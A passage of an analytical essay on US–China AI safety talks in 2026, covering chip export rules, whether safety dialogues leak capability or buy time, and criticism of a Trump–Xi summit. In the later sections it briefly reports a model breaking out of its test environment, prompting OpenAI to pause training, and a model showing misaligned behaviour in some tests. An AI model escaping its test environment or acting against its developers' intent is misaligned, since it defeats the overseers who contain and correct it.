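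The rule may have done more damage at levels below the presidents. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the harm, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment", according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*. After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

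No public evidence links the rule to the apparent absence of the AI session promised for November. Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI's risks, which gives some support to MacCarthy and Schonander's belief that governments can keep the two subjects separate. But one friendly summit is a limited test. Beijing had postponed its decision about retaliation, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January.

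### Do safety talks leak capability?

Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. He would judge each technique by weighing how much safer it makes a model against how much more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

Sheehan's figures are only an illustration, as nobody can measure safety in percentages, and they may make the choice look easier than it is. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on Arena, a widely used benchmark, according to Stanford figures that the Fudan researchers cite. This lead is not comparable to Sheehan's percentages, but when two countries' models are so close, a small gain in capability could matter. If a technique seems too risky to share, Sheehan would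 move the conversation to general approaches to testing.

There seems to be no documented case of a US–China safety dialogue giving away an important capability. That is only mildly reassuring, because the meetings are private and neither side would publicize a leak. The known routes to American technology are better evidence that the talks are not needed for this, since they don't require meeting an American official. McGuire names smuggled chips and distillation, and Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad. Shanghai AI Lab found many of its Western testing tools in published software and papers. The Chinese delegates in Geneva complained about export controls, which seems an unlikely way to collect technical secrets.

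The danger would increase if the talks improved and moved from diplomats comparing principles to engineers comparing the details of their tests. Singer's limits on what to share are meant for this kind of meeting, which the two governments do not yet appear to have held.

### Do they buy time for the side that is behind?

McGuire worries that China benefits from talks while its companies catch up. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) describes the opposite suspicion, writing that safety dialogues "look like delay tactics" when one side believes it is falling behind. On that view, the leader wants to talk about safety so that everyone else will slow down.

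The official dialogue has not visibly slowed either country. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, but it did so because a model had broken out of its test environment. The prospect of talks also did not stop Washington from accusing Chinese companies of distillation in September or issuing the chip rule in November.

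There is better evidence that the wider thaw in relations gave China time. GZERO Media reports that the Trump administration resisted tougher export rules partly because it wanted to keep improving relations with Beijing. In the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that Xi treats his relationship with Trump as a means to "forestall future competitive actions". More than a year passed between the trade truce of October 2025 and the rule on foreign data centres. If the Institute for Progress is right about how much computing power China rents, that year was valuable to Chinese developers.

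China's minerals were probably the main reason for the delay, since the AI dialogue was only about two months old when the rule came out. But Bessent and He run that dialogue as part of the trade talks, so officials who want to protect one have a reason not to disturb the other. This arrangement gives anyone worried about buying time more reason for concern than an exchange of testing methods does.

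### Ceremony or a start

*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the leaders did far too little about safety. Prescott contrasts the White House dinner for Xi in September, which the heads of the big AI companies attended, with those companies' news that week. OpenAI had just announced its pause. Anthropic reported that its newest model showed misaligned behaviour at least 1.5 per cent of the time, and AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved unexpectedly. If a worse incident happens before governments act, Prescott writes, people will remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" in which both presidents and the industry "chose ceremony over action".

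He suspects that the incident channel may be no more than an agreement between Bessent and He Lifeng to take each other's calls. He also cites a report that China had not agreed to the channel. That report was out of date when his article appeared on 30 September, because the Chinese government had announced the channel four days earlier.

Defenders of the summit mostly argue that the two countries could not have agreed to more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". CBS News cited analysts who thought the meeting was still important because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to sign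 a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which could help if either side mistook an AI failure for an attack.

Bresnick is less hopeful about the incident channel, because China struggles to share information and communicate during a crisis. For now, he expects the dialogue at most to help each country better understand the other's position on AI safety. That understanding would be useful and requires neither trust nor chips, but officials have to meet to reach it. According to Head Topics, the channel was still not operating in mid-November, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, much as Prescott had feared.
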